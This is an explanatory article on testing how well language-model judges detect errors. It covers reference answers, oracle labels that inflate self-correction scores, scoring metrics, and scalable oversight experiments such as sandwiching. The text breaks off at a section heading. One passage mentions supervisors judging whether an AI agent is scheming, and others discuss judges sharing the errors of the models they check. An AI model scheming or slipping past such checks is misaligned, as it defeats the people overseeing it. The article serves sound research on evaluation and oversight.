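# Hiding the correct answer when testing how well language models detect errors

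## What is error detection, and where can the correct answer enter a test of it?

Error detection is the task of deciding whether a finished piece of work contains a mistake. In research on large language models (LLMs, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it), one model usually produces the work and another checks it. People use models to check because models write far faster than anyone can check by hand. In many tests of how well a model detects errors, researchers hide the correct answer from it, because someone who uses it in practice seldom has that answer.

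The checking model is the judge; some papers say "error detector" and mean the same thing. What it reads is the candidate answer. A small example will do for most of what follows:

> A baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each. She sells 27 rolls and packs the rest into bags of 3. How many bags does she fill?

A model offers this candidate answer:

> Step 1: 6 × 14 = 84 rolls. Step 2: 84 − 27 = 63 rolls left. Step 3: 63 ÷ 3 = 21. She fills 21 bags.

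Step 2 is wrong. The right figure is 57, which makes 19 bags. The reference answer is "19 bags", which the people running the test accept as correct. A reference solution would also include the working. The label, by contrast, is the verdict on this candidate, here "flawed", and the evaluator uses it to score the judge.

The reference answer and the correctness label are easy to confuse because, in this case, one follows from the other. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps them separate in its notation. Each test item consists of a question (q), a reference answer (gt), a response (r) and a correctness label (y). The judge may be given the first three, but never the label.

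A second candidate makes the same slip in step 2 and then writes 63 ÷ 3 = 19. Its final answer matches the reference, but its reasoning is wrong twice. Whether to label it "correct" or "flawed" depends on what the evaluator counts as an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives each reasoning trace two independent labels, one for the final answer and one for the first wrong step. Of its 237 traces, 130 had no errors, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning. The first wrong step is harder to label correctly. In an earlier round of annotation, pairwise agreement was 0.930 on whether the final answer was correct, 0.859 on whether the trace contained any error, and only 0.434 on which step was the first wrong one.

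Outside arithmetic, even a yes-or-no label for whether a response contains an error can be unreliable. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, built one of the early error-detection benchmarks, with 900 model responses that experts marked as "error" or "no error". They left out ordinary summarisation because people can't settle objectively whether a summary picked out the important content. They included only four kinds of mistake that people can agree on: faulty reasoning, ignored instructions, unfaithfulness to a supplied text, and false facts.

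### Three ways in

The correct answer about the baker's bags can enter a test through the scoring key, the judge's prompt, or the procedure around the judge.

Every test needs an answer key because the evaluator compares the label with the verdict after the judge gives it. Sometimes another model makes this comparison, and the answer in its prompt can look like a leak when it isn't one. For example, *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) planted contradictions between sections of a document and measured whether AI systems reported them. The scoring model received the answer key, including which two sections clashed and how, but the systems under test did not.

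The most obvious place for the correct answer to enter is the judge's prompt. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey, describes a judge as a function of the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item and, optionally, references. For question answering, *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) writes the verdict as v = LLM(q, r, c), where r is the reference and c is the candidate. With the same judge and items, including r gives the reference condition and removing it gives the withheld condition.

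The correct answer can also enter through the test procedure, where it is easier to overlook. Suppose a program has a model revise its solution to the baker's problem repeatedly and stops once the answer is 19. The number 19 never appears in any prompt, but the model can't change a correct answer to a wrong one because the program has already stopped. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a loop of this kind in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* to reproduce earlier results. An oracle label is a true verdict that the system gets in a test but would not have in actual use.

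In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) test a system that generates a solution step by step, checks it, looks for the first wrong step, and tries again from just before that step. Either an oracle or the model itself can do the check. With the oracle, the model searches for errors only in solutions that really are wrong, so it never has to decide whether 21 is right. Samanta and colleagues say they use the oracle to isolate the later stages, which is a good reason, but it means the oracle results aren't evidence about detection.

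Withholding the correct answer concerns only the prompt and the procedure. A paper can therefore truthfully report that the judge saw no reference answer even though the procedure supplied part of the truth.

### What a test can supply or hide

"The correct answer" covers several different pieces of information. For the baker they look like this:

| Information | In the example |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 19 bags |
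| Full solution | 84 baked, 84 − 27 = 57 left, 57 ÷ 3 = 19 |
| Marking scheme | One point each for the rolls baked, the rolls left and the bags |
| Source material | A delivery note stating 14 rolls to a tray, if the figure came from there |
| Existence of an error | "This solution contains a mistake" |
| Location of the error | "The mistake is in step 2" |

Tests of proof grading often vary the first three. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares judges given a reference solution, a marking scheme, both, or neither. A grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) includes both, with marks from 0 to 7, along with the problem, the proof and a warning that the reference is not necessarily the only valid solution.

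Source material differs from the rest of the table because the candidate answer had to be consistent with it, and the model that wrote the answer normally had it. If the tray size came from a delivery note and the candidate used 12 instead of 14, all its arithmetic could be correct and no judge could find the mistake without the note. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) treats this material separately from a reference answer. In its description of ordinary use, general-purpose judges get the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a rubric or a reference. Tools that check summaries or document-based answers also get the source text.

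Hints about the error also vary in how much they reveal. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of faulty reasoning about images, includes a side experiment on 200 examples in which models had to reach the right answer after seeing a flawed chain of reasoning. The flawed chain alone gave almost no improvement, marking the wrong step gave a modest one, and naming the type of error gave the largest. The experiment measures correction, so it doesn't show how much the same hints would help a judge detect errors. But since the improvement depended on the hint, a description of a test should specify what the model was told about the error.

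Here is a prompt for the baker's problem in the withheld condition:

> Read the problem and the solution. Decide whether the solution contains an error, and end with "error" or "no error".
>
> Problem: A baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each. She sells 27 rolls and packs the rest into bags of 3. How many bags does she fill?
>
> Solution: Step 1: 6 × 14 = 84. Step 2: 84 − 27 = 63. Step 3: 63 ÷ 3 = 21. She fills 21 bags.

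The reference condition needs one more line:

> Reference answer: 19 bags.

A prompt that supplies the existence of an error keeps the problem and the solution, leaves out the reference and changes the instruction:

> The solution below contains at least one error. Give the number of the first wrong step.

These are three different tasks. For the first, the judge has to check the subtraction or solve the problem afresh. For the second, it can just compare 21 with 19 and stop. Yan and colleagues require this: their prompt with a reference includes the instruction "Don't verify the correctness of the answer by yourself", which their prompt without one omits. Their comparison of the two conditions therefore changes the instructions as well as the information.

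With the third prompt, the judge can't raise a false alarm, because every item is flawed. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, likewise use only incorrect student solutions. The judge must name the first wrong step, with or without a reference solution in the prompt. Even without the reference solution, the task reveals part of the correct answer, which is that the student's solution contains an error.

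### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a judge reads 100 candidate answers to problems like the baker's, and the labels say that 40 are flawed.

| | Judge flags an error | Judge flags nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 54 | 60 |

Prevalence is the share of answers that contain an error (40/100 = 0.40). Recall is the share of real errors that the judge flags (30/40 = 0.75). The false-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly flags (6/60 = 0.10). Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are right (30/36 ≈ 0.83). It falls as errors become rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

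Recall means little on its own, because a judge that flags everything has a recall of 1. One small model nearly did this in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a test on records of AI agents at work, flagging 397 of 400. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which studies omissions in clinical notes, therefore treats a judge's flag rate on flawed notes and its false-alarm rate on clean ones as a single operating point. It calls detection usable only if the judge beats chance with a false-alarm rate of 10% or below.

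Two common measures squeeze the table into one number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.79

Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of correct answers left unflagged:

(0.75 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.825

A coin flip gets 0.5 on balanced accuracy, and so does a judge that flags everything. The F1 score for random guessing depends on how common errors are. Kamoi and colleagues report a baseline that guesses "error" at random, as often as errors occur in the data. On one of their tasks, it scores an F1 of 62.1 out of 100 for responses from GPT-4 and 80.0 for responses from the weaker Llama 2 70B, because Llama made more mistakes.

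Which judge looks better can depend on the measure. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 items, of which 8.3% are violations. Judge A has a recall of 0.76 and correctly passes 85% of the clean items, while Judge B has a recall of 0.57 and correctly passes 92%. B scores higher on plain accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75.

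Their case for balanced accuracy rests on a short derivation. If a model's true error rate is x, a judge will report

y = recall × x + false-positive rate × (1 − x)

so a true difference Δx between two models shrinks to (recall − false-positive rate) × Δx. For the judge in the table the factor is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. Two models with error rates of 40% and 20% would appear to have rates of 36% and 23%. The factor, known as Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so both measures rank judges identically. This is a strong argument when the aim is to compare models. It is weaker for a clinic, where a missed omission may cost much more than a false alarm, and balanced accuracy counts the two error rates equally.

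### Two kinds of validity

A score can be calculated correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability that the test is meant to measure. The "construct" is that ability, which nobody can measure directly as they could height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the original formulation to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Its two core requirements are that tests of the same ability should agree with one another and that the pattern of agreement should set that ability apart from others.

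*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and broke each into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. For GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. In the baker's case, the phenomenon is detecting errors, the task is to flag or pass a solution, and the metric might be balanced accuracy. If the judge has "19 bags" in its prompt, a high score supports the claim that it can tell whether two answers match, but more evidence is needed to claim that it can find a mistake in a solution. Only 53.4% of the articles in the review offered any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

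Ecological validity is a test's relevance to real settings, so it depends on the setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. A test with the reference answer in the prompt is unrealistic for a tutoring program that checks answers to new problems. Yan and colleagues built such a test for a different use, the training of reasoning models, in which developers reward a model when its answer agrees with a reference they already have. A realistic test for that use includes the reference in the prompt.

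## Why do researchers hide the correct answer from the judging model?

Researchers hide the answer in large part because of work on self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer and tries to improve it. Early studies reported large gains, but some of them used the correct label to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues removed that label in 2023, the models did worse after revising. Safety researchers also hide the answer because people may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't do themselves, without correct answers to check it against.

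### How the label raised the scores

A typical self-correction test from 2023 used three prompts, which asked the model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review. The last two steps could be repeated. Kim and colleagues, with their RCI method, and Shinn and colleagues, with Reflexion, compared each answer with the answer key and had the model try again only if it was wrong.

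Suppose a model answers 100 problems like the baker's and gets 80 right. When it reviews its answers, it changes one in ten of the right ones to wrong ones and corrects one in four of the wrong ones. If it reviews everything, it loses 8 right answers and gains 5, so its score falls from 80 to 77. If the test uses the correct answers to decide which problems the model reviews, it reviews only the 20 it got wrong. It still corrects 5 of them, so its score rises to 85, even though it is no better at reviewing.

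For one round of review, let a be the starting accuracy, s the share of right answers that the model spoils, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The final accuracy is

without the label: a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × r

with the label: a + (1 − a) × r

So the label adds a × s to the score. It also keeps the score from falling below a, so this kind of test can't show that reviewing does harm. In effect, the label is an error detector with a recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0, and its detections are counted as the model's.

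Huang and colleagues first reproduced the earlier gains with the label in place, allowing up to two rounds of revision. Then they removed the label and let the model revise every answer. They used three sets of questions: GSM8K (school arithmetic), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, which the models had to answer from memory). They tested GPT-3.5 on 1,319, 1,221 and 100 questions respectively, and GPT-4 on 200, 200 and 100 to save money. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

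| Model and questions | First answer | With label | Without label, round 1 | Without label, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

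In every row, accuracy rises with the label and is below its starting value after two rounds without it. Some of the differences are small. For example, GPT-4's gain on GSM8K with the label is four questions out of 200.

In one case, GPT-3.5 was asked how much a man spends on yogurt over 30 days if he eats 2 a day and they cost $5.00 for 4. It correctly answered $75, but when it reviewed its work, it wrongly concluded that it had made a mistake and changed the answer to $37.50. If the correct answer had been used to decide when to stop, the process would have ended at $75 and researchers would not have seen this error.

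With the label, wrong answers also get repeated tries, which can raise accuracy a lot even if each try is a random guess. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so if the first choice is wrong, a random pick from the other four has a one in four chance of being right, and if that fails, the next pick has a one in three chance. Huang and colleagues calculated that two rounds of such guessing, starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, would reach 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with its own retries. Starting from GPT-4's first answers, guessing would reach 91.0%, compared with 85.5% for GPT-4's own retries. Four rounds of guessing would reach 100% in both cases.

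Huang and colleagues instructed the model to "find problems with your answer", which presumes that there are some. They suspect that this wording pushed GPT-3.5 towards another option on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant. The drop to 38.1% without the label therefore probably overstates how badly the model judges its own answers. On GSM8K, they tried other review prompts and still found no improvement.

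Newer models do better at correcting their own answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five of them without labels and found that revision helped on every benchmark when they pooled the models' results. The biggest gains came on SAT, where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all items from right to wrong.

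The 2023 finding no longer holds in general, but the reason for hiding the correct answer still does. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed wrong answers to right ones on 12.75% of all items and right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. If researchers had used the correct answers to stop it from revising answers that were already right, its accuracy would have risen to 47.75%.

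### What counts as a fair test

Hiding the correct answer isn't enough to make a test fair. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey of work published up to May 2024, argues that researchers had conflated three different questions, and that each needs its own experiment.

| Question | What the experiment needs |
|---|---|
| Can a model correct its best first answers with its own abilities alone? | The same model and information at both stages, and a comparison with strong first answers |
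| Can it correct them with outside help, such as a search engine or a program that runs code? | First answers that already use this help as far as possible |
| Do the final answers beat those of other methods? | Strong rival methods at a similar computing cost |

All three also need a realistic setup, which the survey defines as one that could be used in an actual application. Using the correct label to decide when to stop fails this condition. So does Reflexion's test on HotpotQA, where the feedback depended on whether the model's answer exactly matched the true one. Kamoi and colleagues write that RCI's practice of leaving right answers alone "unfairly ignores false-positive correction", meaning cases in which the model would have changed an answer that was already right.

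A realistic setup can still be unfair if the first answers are weaker than they need to be. Self-Refine, another well-known method, used examples with wrong target labels in some of its prompts for first answers but gave proper instructions for the revision. In work on removing harmful content, researchers often didn't tell the model to avoid harm until the revision stage. RARR, a method for fixing factual mistakes, searched the web to check answers but not to write them. A user might reasonably want any of these systems, but because the revision stage had better instructions or more information, the improvement from first answer to last doesn't show how well the model finds its own mistakes.

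Huang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on one of Self-Refine's tasks, in which the model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt didn't make clear that the model had to use all of them, but the revision prompt did, and the scores went up. When Huang and colleagues asked for all the concepts at the start, the first answers scored better than Self-Refine's revised ones, and revising those first answers made them worse.

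The survey turns these criticisms into a checklist. Researchers who make a positive claim about any of the three questions must say which question they are asking and must not use oracle information such as the true answer. To claim that a model improves on its best first answers, they must also use good prompts to get those first answers. The survey also recommends measuring the quality of the feedback directly, for instance by its accuracy at detecting errors. ReaLMistake, a benchmark of 900 expert-marked responses, was built to measure this accuracy.

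A separate checklist for negative claims requires researchers who report that self-correction fails to use strong prompts and to disclose if their test left out tools that real users would have. These requirements are useful because a test can just as easily be too hard as too easy.

When Kamoi and colleagues applied these standards, they found no major study in which a prompted model successfully corrected its own answers on general tasks under fair conditions. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code. They concluded that the bottleneck was the feedback, since models could usually improve an answer once they were reliably told what was wrong with it.

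### Telling the model only that it is wrong

That conclusion depends on distinguishing between noticing a mistake and fixing it. A self-correction score measures both together, so a low score could come from a model that never notices its mistakes or from one that notices them but can't fix them. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) separated the two abilities in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* by giving the model one bit of ground-truth information.

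The researchers' main test used 709 mathematics items. Each item showed a question, a selected answer that might be wrong, and four lines of reasoning. The model had to choose the reasoning that best matched the selected answer. The researchers then told the model whether its choice was correct, but never revealed the right choice. They asked it either to reconsider or to choose between confirming and reconsidering. Because the model had been told whether it was wrong, it only had to correct its errors and didn't have to detect them.

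Tao and colleagues report recovery, the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects, and retention, the share of right first answers that it keeps. Ruling out a wrong first answer leaves three options, so guessing randomly among them would give a recovery rate of 33.3%.

| Model | First answers right | Recovery after "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 16.8% |
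| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 41.3% |

Only Claude and DeepSeek-R1 did better than random guessing. GPT-4o matched it, and the other two models recovered about half as many answers as guessing would have. Tao and colleagues think one bit of information is often too little to overturn a confident wrong belief. The questions a model gets wrong are also the ones where it most favors the wrong options, so random guessing has an advantage on them.

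All five models kept between 97% and 99.9% of their correct answers, but a model needs no judgement to keep an answer it has just been told is correct. For the weaker models, much of the benefit came from keeping these answers. Llama scored 77.6% at first, 75.7% when it revised with no signal, and 81.6% when it was told whether its answer was correct, although it repaired only a sixth of its mistakes.

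Tao and colleagues also looked for signs that models could detect errors without the bit, by comparing how often models changed wrong answers and right ones. On mathematics items, models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. They had some sense of where they had gone wrong, but their accuracy still didn't improve. When models guessed a film review's star rating from 1 to 10, the ratio was only about 0.9 to 1.6, so there was little sign of detection.

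Poor feedback may have limited self-correction in the studies that Kamoi and colleagues reviewed, but several of these models failed to repair mistakes even with a perfectly reliable signal. The two findings are compatible if the amount of feedback matters, because an error message from a failed program contains far more information than the word "incorrect". Researchers testing judges therefore need to score detection separately, since a judge might be good at spotting errors and still look useless in a self-correction test.

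The models in the recovery experiment are now old. Tao and colleagues tested two newer ones, but only without the signal. After revision, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 0.42 percentage points and GPT-5.2's fell by 1.07. How well current models would recover on this task is unknown, but the gains that Stav and colleagues found on other tasks suggest they might do better than the older models.

### Supervising work you couldn't do yourself

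Besides inflated scores, another reason to hide the answer comes from the purpose of supervision, and it would hold even if nobody had ever misused a label. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. Checking would be fairly easy if the supervisor could produce the correct answer. The hard cases are those where the supervisor can't, and a test that supplies the answer leaves them out.

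In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) built this idea into an experimental design, which they took from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. It is called "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model. They may use any technique that doesn't involve help from the experts, which rules out anything the experts have already written. The experts take part only at the end, when they evaluate the result.

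In one example, researchers describe a group of people with no medical training who try to get sound medical advice from a model without consulting a clinician or a medical textbook. In a judge test, the textbook corresponds to a reference answer, and the clinician's final evaluation corresponds to the label. The group can't use the textbook because the technique is meant to work eventually on questions for which no textbook exists.

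In a first experiment, Bowman and colleagues had people use an unreliable chatbot to help them answer exam questions and questions about a short story they didn't have time to read in full. With this help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The researchers excluded one of the five participants on each task. On the exam questions, the excluded person had scored 84% without help, compared with 57% for the others, and had beaten the model's best result. The exclusion makes sense because the experiment is about people who don't already know the answers, but it leaves only four people per task.

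Later work divided the roles in the same way. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the judge is itself a model. On some tasks, it must choose between two answers about an article that only the models arguing before it can read. The researchers score its decisions against the dataset's labels, which it never sees. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) supplies flawed solutions annotated by experts for experiments of this kind.

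Supplying the answer also prevents one kind of supervision failure, in which the judge makes the same mistake as the model it checks. In the baker's problem, a judge that also works out 84 − 27 as 63 will pass the wrong solution, but if it has the correct answer, "19 bags", it will catch the error anyway. The reference condition therefore can't show how often this failure would otherwise occur.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much this could matter. They study two models that each decide whether a claim is true. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the models wrongly accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

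p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and err independently, both accept only 0.5% of them. If the weaker model also makes every mistake the better one makes, both accept 5%, ten times as many, even though neither model is less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five datasets and found that up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The models judged fixed claims, not each other's writing, and the researchers suspect that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output.

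One weakness of the oversight argument is that researchers can hide the answer only if somebody has it. They therefore test judges on problems that people can already solve and hope that the results carry over to problems that people can't, which the experiments don't guarantee. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example from AI safety research, where a supervisor may have to decide how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming. Experts are likely to disagree about such questions even after somebody has broken the work into smaller pieces. When they disagree, researchers have no agreed answer to hide from the judge or to score it against.

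Some methods can partly substitute for a known correct answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes that specialists who can't pick the right answer could still rule out options that are definitely wrong, and estimates a model's accuracy from those judgements. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of claims that can't both be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error that can be detected without a label. But if both accept only the false claim, this check misses the error.

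The argument also applies only to information a real supervisor would lack. A supervisor checking a summary normally has the source document. Kumar and colleagues warn that teams with a correct answer may be tempted to show the judge that answer instead of the document.

### Using an oracle on purpose

Kamoi and colleagues are right that experiments using oracle information can't answer any of their three research questions, which are all about whole systems. But researchers also want to know how well a system's parts work, and an oracle can be the best tool available for testing them.

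Samanta and colleagues had this aim when they let an oracle decide which solutions were wrong. They wanted to know whether a model finds its first wrong step more reliably if it writes its reasoning one complete thought at a time. With the oracle, step-by-step writing corrected 34% more of the wrong solutions than the same procedure on unstructured reasoning. Both versions had the oracle and started from the same solutions, so the oracle can't explain the difference. They report a lift of 15–31% for the oracle setting. They report the fully autonomous setting separately, and claim only that their method matches or beats earlier ones there. Many early self-correction papers didn't separate the two settings, and Huang and colleagues complain that some authors mentioned their use of labels only in less prominent parts of the paper.

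An oracle can also show how much a better component could improve a system. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) studies systems that search for documents several times before answering a question. One of its oracles picks the earliest correct answer from those the system would have given after each search. The paper states that no real system could do this, but the oracle's score is the highest that any method choosing among those answers could reach. If that score is barely above the current one, there is little point in training a model to decide when to stop.

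*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) extends the idea of a ceiling to self-correction. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan gave small models the right answers along with the models' own wrong solutions, and asked them to write hints that would lead to the answer without stating it. When the models tried the same questions again with the hints, accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that "failure with oracle access implies failure without it", so these models are unlikely to correct themselves reliably when nobody supplies the answer.

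Failure with an oracle should be strong evidence that a model would also fail in ordinary use, whereas success with one is only weak evidence that it would succeed. The test also favored the models because they retried only questions they had got wrong, so they could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Some of the gain may come simply from having a second try.

Still, the inference assumes that the extra information never makes a model worse and that the model does the same job with and without the oracle. The second assumption fails here. Writing a helpful hint that conceals the answer is a different skill from noticing that a solution is wrong, and a model could write poor hints but be decent at noticing errors. The experiment is good evidence that models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters write poor hints for themselves, but much weaker evidence about how well they would detect the errors.

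## What does a score measure when the judge must work without the answer?

When the prompt for the baker's problem includes the correct answer, "19 bags", the judge only has to compare it with the candidate's answer. Without it, the judge has to solve the problem itself and, if its work doesn't match the candidate's, decide which of the two is wrong. A score when the answer is withheld therefore measures some mixture of solving, checking and knowing when to doubt. A judge can be good at comparing answers and close to useless at these other skills.

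This applies to questions with one right answer, such as arithmetic, multiple choice or a figure computed from a database. When many answers are acceptable, failing to match one of them is much weaker evidence of an error.

### A judge that solves and compares

The simplest judge that could work without the answer ignores the candidate's steps, solves the problem itself, and flags the candidate if their final answers differ. Let s be the probability that the judge solves the problem correctly, and m the probability that, when it gets the problem wrong, it gives the same wrong answer as a flawed candidate.

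If the candidate is right, this judge raises a false alarm whenever its own answer is wrong:

false-positive rate = 1 − s

If the candidate is wrong, the judge flags it after solving the problem correctly, and also after getting the problem wrong in some different way:

recall = s + (1 − s)(1 − m)

| s | m | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
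| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This is only an illustration, and real judges depart from it in ways that matter, but it shows why recall overstates a judge's ability. Suppose the judge miscalculates the baker's subtraction as 84 − 27 = 54 and gets 18 bags. It flags the candidate's 21, and the evaluator counts a hit, although the judge doesn't know the right answer. With m at 0.5, a judge that solves 80% of problems gets a ninth of its hits by this kind of luck, and one that solves half of them gets a third. This luck doesn't affect the false-positive rate, which in this model is exactly the share of problems that the judge can't solve.

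The value of m depends on the question and on who wrote the candidate answer. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so m is 1. With four options and random errors, m is one third. If the same model writes and judges the candidate answer, it will often repeat its errors, so m could be close to 1 even on open questions.

Supplying a correct reference amounts to setting s to 1. If the judge compares perfectly, recall becomes 1, the false-positive rate becomes 0, and balanced accuracy rises by (1 − s)(1 + m)/2. When m is 0.5, the gain is 0.15 for the judge that solves 80% of problems and 0.375 for the one that solves half. The model therefore predicts that a reference helps a little on questions the judge could answer anyway and a lot on questions it couldn't.

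### Where the model goes wrong

The formulas use the same s for correct and flawed candidates, but both models tend to fail on hard problems. Suppose a quarter of the candidates are flawed, and the judge solves 90% of the problems where the candidate is correct but only 50% of those where it is flawed. The judge still solves 80% overall, but it raises fewer false alarms and misses more errors than the formulas give for s = 0.8. Its false-positive rate is 0.10 instead of 0.20, and its recall is 0.75 instead of 0.90.

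Judges do share errors in this way, at least when they mark answers against a rubric, which is a slightly different task. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 items from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, on which one judge had given a wrong verdict. Three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

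The model is too pessimistic in another respect, because a judge can find a bad step without solving the problem. In the baker's case, it could add the 27 rolls back to the 63 that are supposedly left, get 90 instead of 84, and flag step 2 without working out the number of bags. Some errors take even less work to find, such as an answer of 4,000 bags, which is obviously wrong.

The model also assumes that the judge trusts itself. When a judge gets 19 and reads a fluent solution that ends in 21, it may decide that it was the one who slipped. Let d be the probability that it defers to the candidate when the two answers differ. Then

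recall = (1 − d) × (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

false-positive rate = (1 − d) × (1 − s)

With d at 0.5, the first judge in the table drops to a recall of 0.45 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. Deferring at random in this way reduces hits and false alarms in equal proportion. A judge that deferred only when its own solution was unreliable would avoid many false alarms and lose few hits, so knowing when to doubt its solution helps a judge separately from its ability to solve the problem.

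### The same judges with and without the reference

Yan and colleagues ran twelve models as judges on the same 2,000 answers, once with the reference answer and once without. Half of the 2,000 answers are correct, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Without reference | With reference | Gain from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 80.15% | 93.80% | 13.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.90% | 95.80% | 16.90 |
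| Qwen3-8B | 75.75% | 94.00% | 18.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.00% | 83.25% | 8.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.40% | 92.00% | 17.60 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.10% | 81.10% | 19.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.35% | 60.95% | 5.60 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored between 5.6 and 19 points lower without the reference answer. The exception, Llama 3.2 1B, scored below 50% both with and without it. Some of the drop may come from the instructions, which also differed between the two prompts.

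The ranking of the judges changes too. With the reference, the small Qwen3-4B beats Llama 3.3 70B by almost nine points, but without it they're practically tied. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest Qwen model in the comparison, is slightly behind Qwen3-8B with the reference but more than four points ahead without it. Anyone who picked a judge for new problems by its score with the reference could easily pick the wrong one.

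A single score measured with the answer withheld also gives little information about how the judge reached it. In the solve-and-compare model, Qwen3-32B's 78.9% could come from a judge that solves 58% of the problems and never repeats the candidate's errors, or from one that solves 79% and always repeats them. To tell these apart, researchers must also have the judge solve the problems itself.

Comparing an answer with a reference isn't trivial either. Yan and colleagues found that judges given the reference often rejected a correct set of values because it was in a different order, or a correct formula because it wasn't simplified. They built a harder version of the benchmark from 1,000 answers, chosen from cases on which five strong models had split three to two, and the best score with the reference in the prompt was 87.9%. A widely used program that compares mathematical expressions by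 fixed rules scored 66.95% on the ordinary version, well below most of the larger models. So a score in the reference condition measures the ability to recognise that two differently written answers are the same.

Tests require different amounts of this ability, depending on how closely their correct candidates resemble the reference. Kumar and colleagues point out that the reference gives a partly mechanical advantage in one of their tests, because a correct answer there repeats it.

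### Questions the judge can't answer

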